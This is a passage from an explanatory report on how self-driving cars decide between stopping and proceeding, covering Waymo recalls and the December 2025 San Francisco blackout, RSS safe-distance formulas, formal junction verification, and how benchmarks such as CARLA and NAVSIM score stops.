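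Waiting gives the system more evidence but uses up stopping distance. A car at 30 km/h travels about 4 metres in the half second it might take to check a detection again. Checking again helps only if the error is likely to disappear, and a reflection that looks like a pedestrian in one frame may look like one in the next. Slowing down early shortens both the distance the car travels during the check and the distance it needs to stop. With firm braking at 4 metres per second squared, a car needs about 9 metres to stop from 30 km/h and about 2 metres from 15 km/h. A car that approaches the junction slowly therefore has more time to gather evidence before it has to brake, and it is more likely to be outside the conflict area while it waits.

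## Closed lanes, police direction and dark signals on public roads

Waymo's robotaxis have made both kinds of error on public roads. In 2026, some drove into closed freeway lanes, and one drove into a junction after an officer signalled it to stop. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many of them stood waiting at junctions with dark traffic lights.

Much of what outsiders know about the 2026 cases comes from recall reports to NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator. Because Waymo owns its robotaxis, it usually carries out a recall by updating their software or limiting where they drive. It must also report the defect and how it responded. Waymo writes these reports and keeps them short, but they are more specific about failures than its blog posts.

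### Thirteen entries on three days

In June 2026, Waymo recalled the 3,871 cars that could drive on freeways without a human driver. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the defect was that the cars might enter a freeway work zone and drive through it at speed.

The first cases were in Phoenix, where one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs and into planned work zones. Waymo's internal safety committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved the cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active roadworks. The committee restricted freeway driving again, and on 8 June Waymo's safety board decided on a recall.

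CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* includes a passenger's account of one such drive in May. Elliot Slade was travelling from San Mateo to San Francisco when the lanes began to merge. He saw construction signs, flashing lights and police in the distance, and said the car sped up. Police chased it through the work zone before it left the freeway for a residential area.

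Waymo said the cars failed to recognise the work zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The Phoenix cases fit the first cause. For the Bay Area cases, Waymo joined the two causes with "and/or", so we can't tell how many of the seven entries each one explains.

A car can detect every cone in a row and still drive through them if its software gets the priorities wrong. Many path-planning programs give each possible path a penalty and choose the path with the lowest. In an invented example, staying in lane beside a merging lorry has a penalty of 10 and crossing the cones has a penalty of 6, so the car crosses the cones. Raising the cone penalty to 20 would keep the car in its lane, but only if it recognises the cones as a closure. If it classifies them as a few stray objects with a gap between them, the higher penalty doesn't apply. Waymo didn't identify the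 other hazards or explain how its software weighs them.

The new software addressed both causes. It also slows the car when it detects a possible work zone, a form of graceful degradation that doesn't require certainty. Outside the car, Waymo improved how it identifies planned work zones and gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that has entered one. It started updating the cars on 16 June and began resuming freeway driving on 25 June.

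All thirteen entries happened on three dates. Waymo's cars run much the same software, so if one misreads a closure, the others that pass it that night are likely to misread it too. Human drivers differ more from one another, so the next driver may not repeat the mistake.

In a similar but smaller incident in April 2024, six Waymo cars got stuck on a closed ramp in San Francisco. A company spokesperson told The San Francisco Standard that the first car had pulled over in an area blocked by cones, and that other cars, some with human drivers, had followed it into the closure (*Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp*, 2024). The first car couldn't reroute because its only other path, the freeway, was outside its operational design domain. Waymo still required a human driver there.

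### The autumn entries and California's ban

Even after the June fix, Waymo's cars had eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 19 November Waymo filed another recall, which covered 4,488 cars with the fifth or sixth generation of its system, apparently the whole fleet.

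According to Waymo's description of the defect in The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a car may, in unusual circumstances, enter a closed freeway lane and continue driving in it. The description doesn't give the cause. The June software may have failed at closures it was supposed to handle, or the cars may have met a kind of closure it didn't cover.

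On 6 November, a Waymo car also tried to get past a "traffic break" on Interstate 280. In a traffic break, according to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, highway patrol cars with flashing lights weave slowly across all the lanes to hold back the vehicles behind them, usually so that crews can clear debris or a crash. Potter writes in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* that the robotaxi edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitated. Officers closed the gap, and the car rejoined the stopped traffic. Rivers adds that the car briefly drove onto the shoulder.

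A traffic break is a moving closure without cones or signs, so no map would include it and a better cone detector wouldn't help. Hogan doubts the robotaxi would have hit anything, but points out the danger of a car driving down a road that police or workers believe they have closed.

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The DMV's spokesman said they "pose an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that the DMV cited three entries in Burlingame, south of San Francisco. These are probably the three incidents of 9 November. However, Rivers says three cars entered the day before the traffic break, which doesn't fit the date Potter gives for the break.

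Waymo stopped its driverless freeway trips in the rest of the country a week after the ban. At the end of November it was still working on a remedy. Keeping the cars off freeways prevents more of these entries, but it doesn't make the cars better at recognising closed lanes, which city streets also have.

### An officer the car could no longer see

The second November recall concerns junctions where police or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* summarises Waymo's account of the 8 May 2026 crash that led to it. An officer signalled the car to stop, and it stopped at the stop line. Crossing traffic then came between the car and the officer. The junction then appeared clear, so the car drove in and hit a vehicle coming out from behind a large obstruction.

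TecnoAndroid and AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* both conclude that the car did not retain the police officer's signal after losing sight of the officer. That is the most natural reading, but the car could also have retained a record of the officer and wrongly treated the instruction as no longer in force.

Either way, the car made a second mistake by treating a junction as clear when an obstruction hid part of it. This is especially risky where an officer is directing traffic, because drivers the officer has waved through have little reason to expect a car from the side, so they may not slow down.

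The obvious remedy is to make the car remember the officer's signal, but the car must also stop obeying it at the right time. If the memory lasts only 5 seconds, a line of lorries that takes 10 seconds to pass could cause the same crash again. A car that never forgets the signal will stall, because it will still be waiting after the officer has left. Keeping a record of the past also adds a risk, since research driving policies given such a record often learned to repeat their previous action.

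Waymo began sending out an update in mid-September, four months after the crash, and finished on 6 November. According to TecnoAndroid, the case became public only with the November recall, partly because Waymo and NHTSA had been discussing how the cars should handle manual traffic control. Reports of the recall describe the update as improving the cars' response to manual commands, but don't explain how a car now decides that a signal has expired.

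An earlier collision also followed a correct stop for an officer. In November 2024, a Waymo car in San Francisco stopped for a traffic control officer in a crosswalk as the light turned red. According to the crash report that Waymo filed with NHTSA (2024), the car then reversed about one car length while the light was still red. The report describes a collision involving a pickup truck and lists no injuries.

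Waymo's cars have made a similar mistake around school buses. In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and wait until the lights go off. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo acknowledged that some of its cars stopped, or began to stop, and then drove on while the lights were still flashing or the stop arm was still out. Unless something hid the bus, the signal was still visible, so forgetting doesn't explain the mistake.

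That software update may not have worked either. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into nearly 3,000 Waymo cars after many reports of them passing stopped school buses. The Straits Times reports that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy. A count of violations alone can't show whether the cars got worse, since the fleet may also have encountered more buses. But these violations, together with the autumn lane entries, are a good reason not to treat a completed software update as proof of a fix.

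### Dark signals in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. The layout of the affected junctions hadn't changed, but the lights no longer controlled who went first.

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then take turns. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes, though, a car sends remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and waits for their answer. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

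Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account to the California Public Utilities Commission, which oversees robotaxi passenger services in the state. Waymo detected the first dark signals around noon, and its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above their usual number, and staff took longer to answer. Some cars stood at dark junctions while they waited, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 pm.

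A modest shortage of staff can cause long waits. Suppose staff can answer 300 requests an hour and 360 arrive. After an hour, 60 cars are waiting, and the last in line won't get an answer for 12 minutes. The queue keeps growing as long as requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. Normally, one car's request is mostly independent of another's, but a power cut makes hundreds of cars send the same request at once.

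The cars also blocked one another. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that staff might have to free certain cars first, which is hard if the system treats each car as independent. A car in the middle of a queue can't proceed, even with permission, until the car in front has moved.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops that met the state's definition of a "stoppage event", which is a stop of at least two minutes where the car can't proceed without outside help. Waymo says that over 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and that workers or first responders had to retrieve the rest. SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, counts at least 63 manual retrievals, which matches Waymo's percentage. SFCTA's figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis must be a count of stops, since only 829 cars were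 in the area.

The 1,593 stops don't give a failure rate for dark signals. Waymo says that some had other causes, such as ordinary traffic, and that it can't be sure every car needed the help it received. Even if all the stops had been at dark signals, there would have been fewer than one stop for every four successful crossings. But the count leaves out waits of under two minutes. It also doesn't distinguish cars waiting at the stop line from cars inside the conflict area, although the commission had asked about reports of cars stopped in the middle of intersections.

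Accounts of the harm differ too. At a hearing on 9 January, a Waymo representative said that stalled cars had obstructed first responders' vehicles in a "small number of instances" (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). In its written answer three weeks later, Waymo said only that it knew of two cases in which first responders had moved a car themselves. SFCTA reports that at least three cars directly hindered emergency services and that an ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. SFMTA, the city's transport agency, also counts three events that affected the fire department, but cautions that the city's records are incomplete.

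Waymo has since made two main changes. Staff now get an alert when requests from cars about dark signals suddenly increase, so they can respond sooner. The company can also mark a whole region as having a power cut. Cars there can then treat an unlit signal as part of the power cut, so they send fewer requests and can cross more decisively.

### Opposite errors, opposite fixes

Waymo had to make its cars more willing to proceed in some situations and less willing in others.

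| Case | What the cars did wrong | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway work zones, spring 2026 | Went on | Better recognition and priorities, lower speed when unsure |
| Closed freeway lanes, autumn 2026 | Went on | No driverless freeway trips for now |
| Officer directing traffic, May 2026 | Stopped, then went on too early | Software update |
| School buses, 2025 | Stopped, then went on too early | Software update, now under NHTSA review |
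| Dark signals, December 2025 | Waited too long | Information about power cuts, fewer requests for confirmation |

As with the braking threshold, more caution in general would have reduced the first four problems but made the last one worse.

A car can request help only if its software detects a problem. At the dark signals in San Francisco, the software flagged the situation as uncertain, so the cars waited and requested help. In Phoenix, the software didn't recognise the closure signs, so the cars sent no requests. More remote staff would have shortened the queue in San Francisco but wouldn't have kept the Phoenix cars off the closed ramps.

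The car can also detect the hazard and still respond too weakly. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (May 2026) that on faster roads its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane they had detected as possibly impassable. This resembles how the research model Alpamayo often braked too little for an obstacle in its lane, although nothing published shows that the causes are the same.

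The fix for dark signals could make cars more likely to miss or disregard police directions. During the San Francisco power cut, police directed traffic by hand at some junctions. A car programmed to expect dark signals and cross those junctions more decisively must still detect an officer directing traffic, and keep following the officer's directions when a lorry blocks its view. The crash in May happened several months after Waymo announced its changes for power cuts, but there is no evidence that those changes contributed to it.

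Where a car stops also matters. About a week after the freeway ban, a Waymo car stopped on railway tracks in San Diego just as the barriers came down. Mondo's *Robotaksi završio na šinama, pa ubacio u rikverc i probio rampu* reports that the two passengers got out and the empty car then reversed through a barrier, breaking its rear window. Nobody was hurt. Reversing through the barrier was probably better than staying on the tracks, so the more important mistake was stopping there. The city's transit operator is investigating why the car stopped there.

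### Waymo's crash rate and rare layouts

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the autumn closed-lane cases, and its overall safety figures are very good. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026) covers the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, in which its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Rivers also cites a company figure of 95% fewer serious crashes.

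If the comparison is sound, Waymo's cars could prevent many injuries even if they remained bad at closed lanes. But closed lanes make up so little of the driving that an average over all those miles is very weak evidence of how the cars handle them.

Suppose that comparable human drivers have one injury crash per million miles. Over 270 million miles, that would be 270 crashes, and 82% fewer would be about 49. Now suppose that one mile in 10,000, or 27,000 miles, involves a closed lane, a dark signal or an officer directing traffic. If Waymo's cars crashed there at ten times the average human rate, they would have about 0.3 injury crashes, and the overall reduction would be 81.9% instead of 82%. At a hundred times the human rate, it would still be about 81%. These figures are invented, but they show that a serious weakness in these situations could barely change the average.

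An injury-crash rate also leaves out most of what went wrong in these cases, such as a car driving through roadworks without hitting anyone or delaying an ambulance. The autumn entries happened after the period the analysis covers. The average also reflects where Waymo chose to drive. When its cars did badly in freeway work zones, the company took them off freeways, which was sensible but means the average includes fewer miles from the places where they perform worst.

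The average covers everyone who shares the road with a Waymo, but a car in a closed lane mostly endangers the people working there. California's DMV based its ban on that danger, which a good record on ordinary streets doesn't rule out.

It is encouraging that no collisions occurred in the closed lanes, but eleven incidents are too few to show that such entries are safe. If each had carried a 20% chance of a collision, the chance of seeing none would still have been about 9%. This calculation also assumes the incidents were independent, but three happened on the same day and may have involved the same closure.

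Human drivers also mishandle closures, as some did on the San Francisco ramp in 2024. The recall figures include the cars' failures but not the closures they passed without trouble, so we can't tell from them whether the cars handle closures better or worse than people do. A more useful measure would be the share of closures that the cars handled correctly, compared with the share for human drivers at the same places.

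## Calculating whether a stop is dangerous

Whether a stop puts anyone at risk depends on where the car stopped, who was approaching and how soon they could brake. California's regulator counted stops after the San Francisco power cut, but a count doesn't show which ones were dangerous. A fairly simple calculation using those positions and speeds can show whether a stop was dangerous, although the result depends on what the calculation assumes about the other driver.

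### A rule for the car behind

The best-known method is responsibility-sensitive safety, or RSS. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) introduced it at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They reason that no car can guarantee it will never crash, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway can't prevent the others from hitting it. RSS therefore turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into exact rules. Each rule has a condition, such as a minimum gap, and a proper response, which is what a driver must do when the condition no longer holds. A proof shows that nobody collides if everyone follows the rules.

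For two cars in one lane, the minimum gap is:

gap = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + a × ρ)² / (2 × b) − v_f² / (2 × B)

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear car and the front car.
- ρ is the rear driver's response time.
- a is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time.
- b is the braking the rear car must then manage, usually a comfortable rate.
- B is the hardest braking expected of the front car.

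The minimum safe gap is the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, plus its braking distance, minus the distance in which the front car can stop. A negative result counts as zero. If the actual gap is smaller than this minimum, the rear car must brake at b or harder once the response time is over, or stay still if it has already stopped.

The proof works by induction. At the moment the gap first becomes too small, it is still just long enough for the rear car to respond and stop. The cars therefore cannot collide before the gap is safe again or the rear car has stopped. The same argument applies each time the gap becomes too small again. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proved the one-lane case in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with physical movement.

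### A hard stop with a car behind

Suppose a robotaxi and the car behind it are both travelling at 12 metres per second (43 km/h). The response time is 1 second, the possible acceleration is 2 metres per second squared, comfortable braking is 4 and emergency braking is 8. The safe gap is 12 + 1 + 24.5 − 9 = 28.5 metres, but a driver who keeps the familiar two-second gap is only 24 metres behind.

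If the robotaxi makes an emergency stop, it comes to rest in 9 metres, so the car behind has 33 metres to stop. In the worst case, the driver behind speeds up for a second before braking and hits the robotaxi at 6 metres per second, or about 22 km/h. If the driver instead holds a steady speed for that second, the car stops 3 metres short, but it would still crash if the driver took more than 1.25 seconds to react.

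The robotaxi can avoid this by braking more gently. If it never brakes harder than 4 metres per second squared, the safe gap falls to 19.5 metres, and the two-second gap is enough even in the worst case.

The result also depends on the values used in the formula. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a very high B makes the proof cover more real situations but also makes cars extremely defensive. With no limit on B, a driver has to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, which in this example requires a gap of 37.5 metres. The researchers want regulators to set the values.

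*SanDRA* (2025) uses a similar formula for the German rule that drivers must be able to stop even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. This formula leaves out acceleration during the response time, so the same figures give a minimum gap of 21 metres. The driver 24 metres behind the robotaxi is far enough back under this formula but too close under RSS.

### Responsibility and risk

Under RSS, the driver behind is responsible for this crash because the gap was too small. The one-lane rule allows the front car to brake at any rate up to B, with or without a reason, so this result doesn't show that the robotaxi was right to stop.

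*Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) proves a version of the RSS guarantee that a car following the policy won't be responsible for an accident, but its passengers can still be hurt in one. If one in ten drivers behind a robotaxi is too close or too slow to cope with an emergency stop, ten needless emergency stops will cause one crash on average, and the robotaxi won't be responsible for it. To estimate the risk, researchers need to know how closely people follow and how quickly they react, so the next section covers real braking crashes.

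RSS requires a driver to avoid an accident that someone else would cause, if the driver can do so without causing another. That duty begins when the situation is dangerous and the other driver has failed to respond properly, so it doesn't rule out a needless stop before then.

Another way to assign responsibility is to ask what a competent driver could have done. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) replays a simulated crash with a reference driver model from UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping. If the model avoids the crash by braking, the crash was preventable. If it doesn't, the crash may still have been preventable, for example by swerving. This test doesn't estimate how often a needless stop leads to a crash.

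### A stop in front of a crossing car

Suppose the robotaxi enters the conflict area at 5 metres per second and must travel 15 metres to clear it, which takes 3 seconds. A crossing car is 60 metres away and travelling at 14 metres per second (50 km/h), so it arrives in 4.3 seconds. If the robotaxi keeps going, it clears the area 1.3 seconds before the car arrives.

If the self-driving car stops inside the junction, safety depends on the driver of the crossing car. Braking at 6 metres per second squared, the crossing car needs 14² / (2 × 6) = 16.3 metres to stop, so its driver has to start braking within the next 43.7 metres, or about 3.1 seconds.

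The driver may not use all of that time, because a robotaxi that is still moving looks as though it will clear the junction. The table shows what happens if the robotaxi stops at different moments and the driver needs 1.5 seconds to react. It leaves out the short time the robotaxi takes to slow down.

| Robotaxi stops after | Crossing car's distance | Time left to start braking | Result with a 1.5-second reaction |
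|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 60 m | 3.1 seconds | Stops 23 m short |
| 1 second | 46 m | 2.1 seconds | Stops 9 m short |
| 2 seconds | 32 m | 1.1 seconds | Hits at 29 km/h |
| 2.5 seconds | 25 m | 0.6 seconds | Hits at 44 km/h |

The most dangerous moment to stop is just before the robotaxi would have cleared the junction. In practice, the other driver might be able to steer around it, because only its rear might still be in the way. But a system that stops at once for any problem could turn a safe crossing into a crash, so choosing between stopping and clearing the junction is an important part of fallback design.

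### What time-based measures miss

Researchers with thousands of recorded encounters often use two simpler measures that need no assumptions about braking, although both can be misleading when a car stops. Time to collision is how long two road users would take to collide if both kept their current speed and direction. Post-encroachment time is the time between one road user leaving the conflict area and the next one arriving.

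In the one-lane example, the two cars travel at the same speed, so the time to collision is infinite until the robotaxi brakes, even though the gap is too small for an emergency stop. In the crossing example, the measure predicts no collision while the robotaxi is moving. If the robotaxi stops after 2 seconds, the time to collision suddenly becomes 2.3 seconds. That figure overstates the safety margin, because the other driver has only 1.1 seconds left to start braking. For a robotaxi stalled just beyond a blind bend, the time to collision is undefined until another car approaches.

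Post-encroachment time has a more basic problem, since it requires the first car to leave. If the robotaxi drives straight through, the figure is 1.3 seconds. If it stalls and the other driver brakes to a stop a few centimetres away, there is no figure while the robotaxi stays there. If the robotaxi eventually leaves and the other car crosses 3 seconds later, the figure is 3 seconds, so the near miss looks safer than the uneventful crossing.

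A low post-encroachment time doesn't always mean a collision either. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) tested Autoware, an open-source driving system, with people crossing the road away from a crosswalk. Autoware hit them in 78 of 99 runs, but three of the other runs had a post-encroachment time of zero. The runs without a collision came from seven test cases, and in five of those cases Autoware passed the crossing point before the pedestrian.

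How hard the other driver has to brake is a more useful measure for a stopped car. If the robotaxi stops after 1 second and the other driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, braking at 3.9 m/s² is enough. If the robotaxi stops after 2 seconds, the driver needs to brake at 8.9 m/s² with the same reaction time, which is close to the limit on a dry road.

### Why the one-lane rule fails at junctions

The RSS formula for one lane measures the gap between two cars along the lane they share. Crossing cars share only the small area where their paths overlap, so it isn't obvious which one is in front.

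Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain that the one-lane definitions would cause needless braking. Relative to the main road's lane, a car approaching on a side road is moving sideways very fast. A car with priority on the main road would therefore slow down for it, even if the side-road car was about to stop at a stop sign.

They therefore give separate rules for paths that cross. Two cars are a safe distance apart if the one without priority can still stop before the other's path. Otherwise, the distance is safe if the car further from the overlap can stop behind the other one, or if the two can't reach the same point at the same time. A driver with priority may still have to brake. In one of their examples, a driver with a green light must brake for a car that is stuck in the junction facing a red light, if there is enough distance. A driver approaching a stalled robotaxi has the same duty.

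RSS software may lack suitable junction rules. Karimi and Duggirala (2022), in *Automatic Generation of Test-cases of Increasing Complexity for Autonomous Vehicles at Intersections*, tested the CARLA simulator's autopilot on a left turn at a four-way stop, with and without RSS. Both versions passed with one other car, only the RSS version passed with two, and both failed with three. Either a collision or a broken traffic rule counted as a failure. Haydon, Bondu and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving*, say the RSS version behaved dangerously because it used what was essentially the one-lane rule.

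### Proving when full braking is safe

Haydon and colleagues then worked out when braking as hard as possible is provably safe at a junction. In their scenario, a car turns right across oncoming traffic in a country that drives on the left, and both directions have a green light. The turning car keeps its speed for a response time of 0.3 seconds, then brakes at 5 metres per second squared until it stops. The oncoming car can brake, cruise or accelerate until 0.3 seconds after the turning car enters the conflict area, after which it brakes.

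At those settings, a car turning at 5 metres per second stops in 4 metres. In the earlier example, the car must travel 15 metres to clear the conflict area, so an order to stop during the first 11 metres would leave it inside.

The team's program derives the safety condition as follows:

1. It divides each car's movement into stages, such as before, inside and past the conflict area, or cruising, braking and stopped.
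2. It combines the two cars' stages into every sequence that could occur.
3. It marks every state with both cars in the conflict area as unsafe.
4. It works backwards from the end states, finding the positions and speeds at each stage that can't lead to an unsafe state.

The result at the first stage is a condition on the two cars' starting positions and speeds. To cover everything the oncoming driver might do, the program tracks the fastest and slowest possible versions of the driver's car. The derivation took a couple of minutes, with a few simple hints from the researchers.

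The condition is true if the two cars can never be in the conflict area together. The turning car can stop before the area, pass through it before the oncoming car arrives, or enter after the oncoming car has left. It can also stop inside the area if the oncoming car can always stop in time.

The researchers checked the condition in a simulator, using 2,916 combinations of starting positions and speeds. They ran each combination with eight behaviours by the oncoming car, for 23,328 runs in total.

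| | Condition true | Condition false |
|---|---|---|
| No collision in any of the eight runs | 2,296 | 62 |
| Collision in at least one run | 0 | 558 |

Full braking therefore failed to prevent a collision in at least one run for 19% of the starting combinations. The grid gives equal weight to ordinary approaches and to hopeless ones, such as a car 5 metres from the centre at 65 km/h, so this figure isn't a crash rate for real traffic. Some of the 558 might have been safe if the turning car had accelerated out of the way. The 62 apparent false warnings may include real dangers, since eight behaviours can't cover everything an oncoming driver might do.

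The condition was strict enough to prevent every collision without ruling out many safe stops. But the simulated cars behaved as the proof assumes, so the test supports the derivation more than it supports the assumptions. The most doubtful assumption is the response time. At 14 metres per second, an oncoming car travels about 4 metres in 0.3 seconds and 21 metres in 1.5 seconds. With a realistic human response time, full braking would be provably safe from fewer starting positions.

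*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes a "shield", software that blocks unsafe actions, for a car meeting one other car at an uncontrolled junction. The shield is designed to prevent a collision however the other car brakes or accelerates, even when information about that car arrives late. This is a stronger requirement than one that relies on the other driver to respond.

*Distributed Platoon Control for Safe and Smooth Crossing at an Unsignalized Intersection* (2026) instead relies on every car using the same controller. It proves that cars that start close to the right formation settle into a steady pattern of crossing, and in its simulation 21 cars crossed without a collision. The proof doesn't apply to junctions with human drivers or where a car stalls.

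### Safety and liveness

A car could avoid driving into anyone by never moving, so engineers need to require progress as well as safety. A safety property means that something bad never happens, such as two cars being in the conflict area together. A liveness property means that something good eventually happens, such as the car getting across.

*Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) proves both safety and liveness for a simplified model of Autoware's path-following controller. In the logic it uses, safety must hold in every possible run, but liveness requires only that at least one possible run reaches the goal, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the car will always get there. The controller only follows a path it has received, so the proof also doesn't cover whether the car will decide to enter a junction.

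*Rules of the Road* (Cai, Phan-Minh and colleagues, 2020) points out that RSS guarantees safety but not progress. It presents a protocol in which cars share their intentions and settle conflicts by priority. As a backup plan, each car always keeps enough room to brake to a complete stop. The paper proves that the protocol is safe in all traffic, but it proves progress only for sparse traffic. In dense traffic, cars can fill a loop of streets so that each waits for the one ahead to move.

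Bozga and Sifakis (2024), in *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems*, warn that excessive caution can cause deadlocks. Their autopilot approaches a junction ready to stop, then crosses as soon as a clearance condition is true. At a yield sign, the condition is:

V × T + braking distance from V ≤ D

V is the speed limit on the crossing road, T is the time the robotaxi needs to clear the conflict area, and D is the distance to the approaching car. If the limit is 14 metres per second, the required distance in the earlier example is 42 + 16.3 = 58.3 metres. The other car is 60 metres away, so the robotaxi may enter if there is also room for it beyond the conflict area.

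This leaves a margin of only 1.7 metres, or about 0.1 seconds, if the robotaxi stalls just before it gets clear. Allowing the other driver 1.5 seconds to react would raise the required distance by 21 metres, to 79.3 metres. The robotaxi would then be safer if it stalled, but it would reject gaps that it could normally use. In steady traffic, that could bring back the freezing robot problem.

Under Bozga and Sifakis' rule for traffic lights, a car must not enter a junction while another vehicle is in it, even on green. If every car obeys, a robotaxi stalled in the junction causes no collisions, but no other car can cross until it moves.

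Liveness usually means that a car must eventually make progress, but it sets no deadline, so it wouldn't prevent long delays. A car that stands in a junction for 40 minutes and then drives on would still meet this requirement. A practical requirement needs a time limit, such as the two minutes after which California counts a stop as a "stoppage event".

Another option is to treat a stall as a safety failure even if nothing hits the car. *CoSafe* (2026) does this with a roadside unit that receives the planned paths of connected self-driving cars. The paper defines a safe junction as one without collisions, stop-signal hazards, deadlocks or stalls. When the unit detects one of these hazards, it sends the car a new path.

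## How benchmarks, testers and regulators label a stop

Most people who test or regulate self-driving cars use simpler rules than calculating whether a stop was dangerous, such as deducting points for lost progress or counting crashes. A research model that stalls in the middle of a junction can therefore lose half its score on one benchmark and nothing on another.

### What a stop costs in CARLA

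The public leaderboard for the CARLA simulator ranks models by a driving score. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* gives the formula for one route:

driving score = R / (1 + C)

R is the percentage of the route that the car completes, and C is the sum of its penalties. Hitting a pedestrian adds 1.0 to C, hitting another vehicle adds 0.7, and running a red light adds 0.4. Standing still adds nothing, but if the car does nothing for 180 seconds of simulated time, the software ends the route and the car keeps its score so far.

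A stall halfway along a clean route therefore scores 50. A car that hits another vehicle in the junction and then finishes the route scores 100 / 1.7, or about 59. Driving more slowly than nearby traffic also carries a penalty of up to 0.4, but the software applies it each time the car completes a quarter of the route, and a stalled car never completes another quarter.

Until March 2025, the scoring could favor stopping even more because penalties compounded. CARLA's developers found that entrants were ending their drives early to avoid further penalties. Suppose a car hits one vehicle in every tenth of the route, and each collision multiplies its score by 0.6. It would score 7.2 if it stopped for good after a fifth of the route, but only 0.6 if it finished. Under the new formula, it would score 8.3 for stopping and 12.5 for finishing.

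Bench2Drive, which runs in CARLA, still multiplies its penalties. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* describes two ways of scoring slow driving on the benchmark. The first multiplies the score by 0.7 for each speed infraction, so a hesitant car that finishes its route with four infractions scores 24. The second, which most recent papers use, moves speed into a separate efficiency measure, so the same car scores 100. According to *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), the efficiency measure compares the car's speed with the surrounding traffic at 20 points along the route, so one long stop may affect only one or two of those comparisons.

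Bench2Drive also reports a success rate, the share of routes that a car completes in time and without violations. A route that ends in a stall always fails, however safe the stopping place. The success rate and the driving score can favour different models. In the simulated work zones of *WZPlanner* (2026), SimLingo had the best success rate, but another model had the best driving score. The researchers included runs that ended in a stall in their averages. Leaving them out would have improved the averages of any model that got stuck on the hardest routes.

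### Short clips and stationary cars

A plan to stand still can score 58 out of 100 on NAVSIM, and sometimes it loses no points. According to *NAVSIM*, the software ignores low progress if its rule-based planner could not have safely driven 5 metres. This rule is sensible for a car waiting behind a queue.

NAVSIM exempts collisions that happen while the car is standing still. This is fair in the first version, where the recorded traffic can't brake for a stopped car, but it also leaves out the main danger of stopping in a conflict area. *FPD-Drive* (2026) reports that in the second version, traffic in the computer-generated part of the test responds to the car's plan. Whether a needless stop then looks dangerous depends on how well the simulated drivers react, and real drivers may react more slowly.

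NAVSIM's score is a simplified version of the one in nuPlan, a closed-loop benchmark built on recorded traffic. nuPlan adds a minimum for progress, which *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) lists as a multiplier of 0 or 1. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) gives the minimum as 20% of the distance the recorded driver covered. *CaRL* (2025) gives the weights for the rest of the score: 5 each for progress and time to collision, 4 for keeping to the speed limit, and 2 for comfort.

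With those weights, a car that stops after 20% of the recorded driver's distance can score (5 × 0.2 + 5 + 4 + 2) / 16, or 75 out of 100, but one that stops after 19% scores 0. The same stop can fall on either side of the threshold, depending on how far before it the clip begins. In *nuPlan-R* (2025), where traffic reacts to the car, a score of 0 also counts as a failed scenario, in the same category as a severe collision.

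### One drive under seven rules

Suppose a car has to drive a 400-metre route with a left turn in the middle. In one version, it stalls in the conflict area after 200 metres. In another, it stops there for 20 seconds and then finishes the route. In the third, it doesn't stop, hits another car and then finishes. Nothing else goes wrong.

*DriveHierarchy* (2026), a benchmark for vision-language models, multiplies the score by 0.7 if the car gets stuck and by 0.2 if it hits another vehicle. In NAVSIM, the scene starts when the car has already stopped or is about to crash.

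| Rule | Stalls in the junction | Stops for 20 seconds, then finishes | Hits a car, then finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
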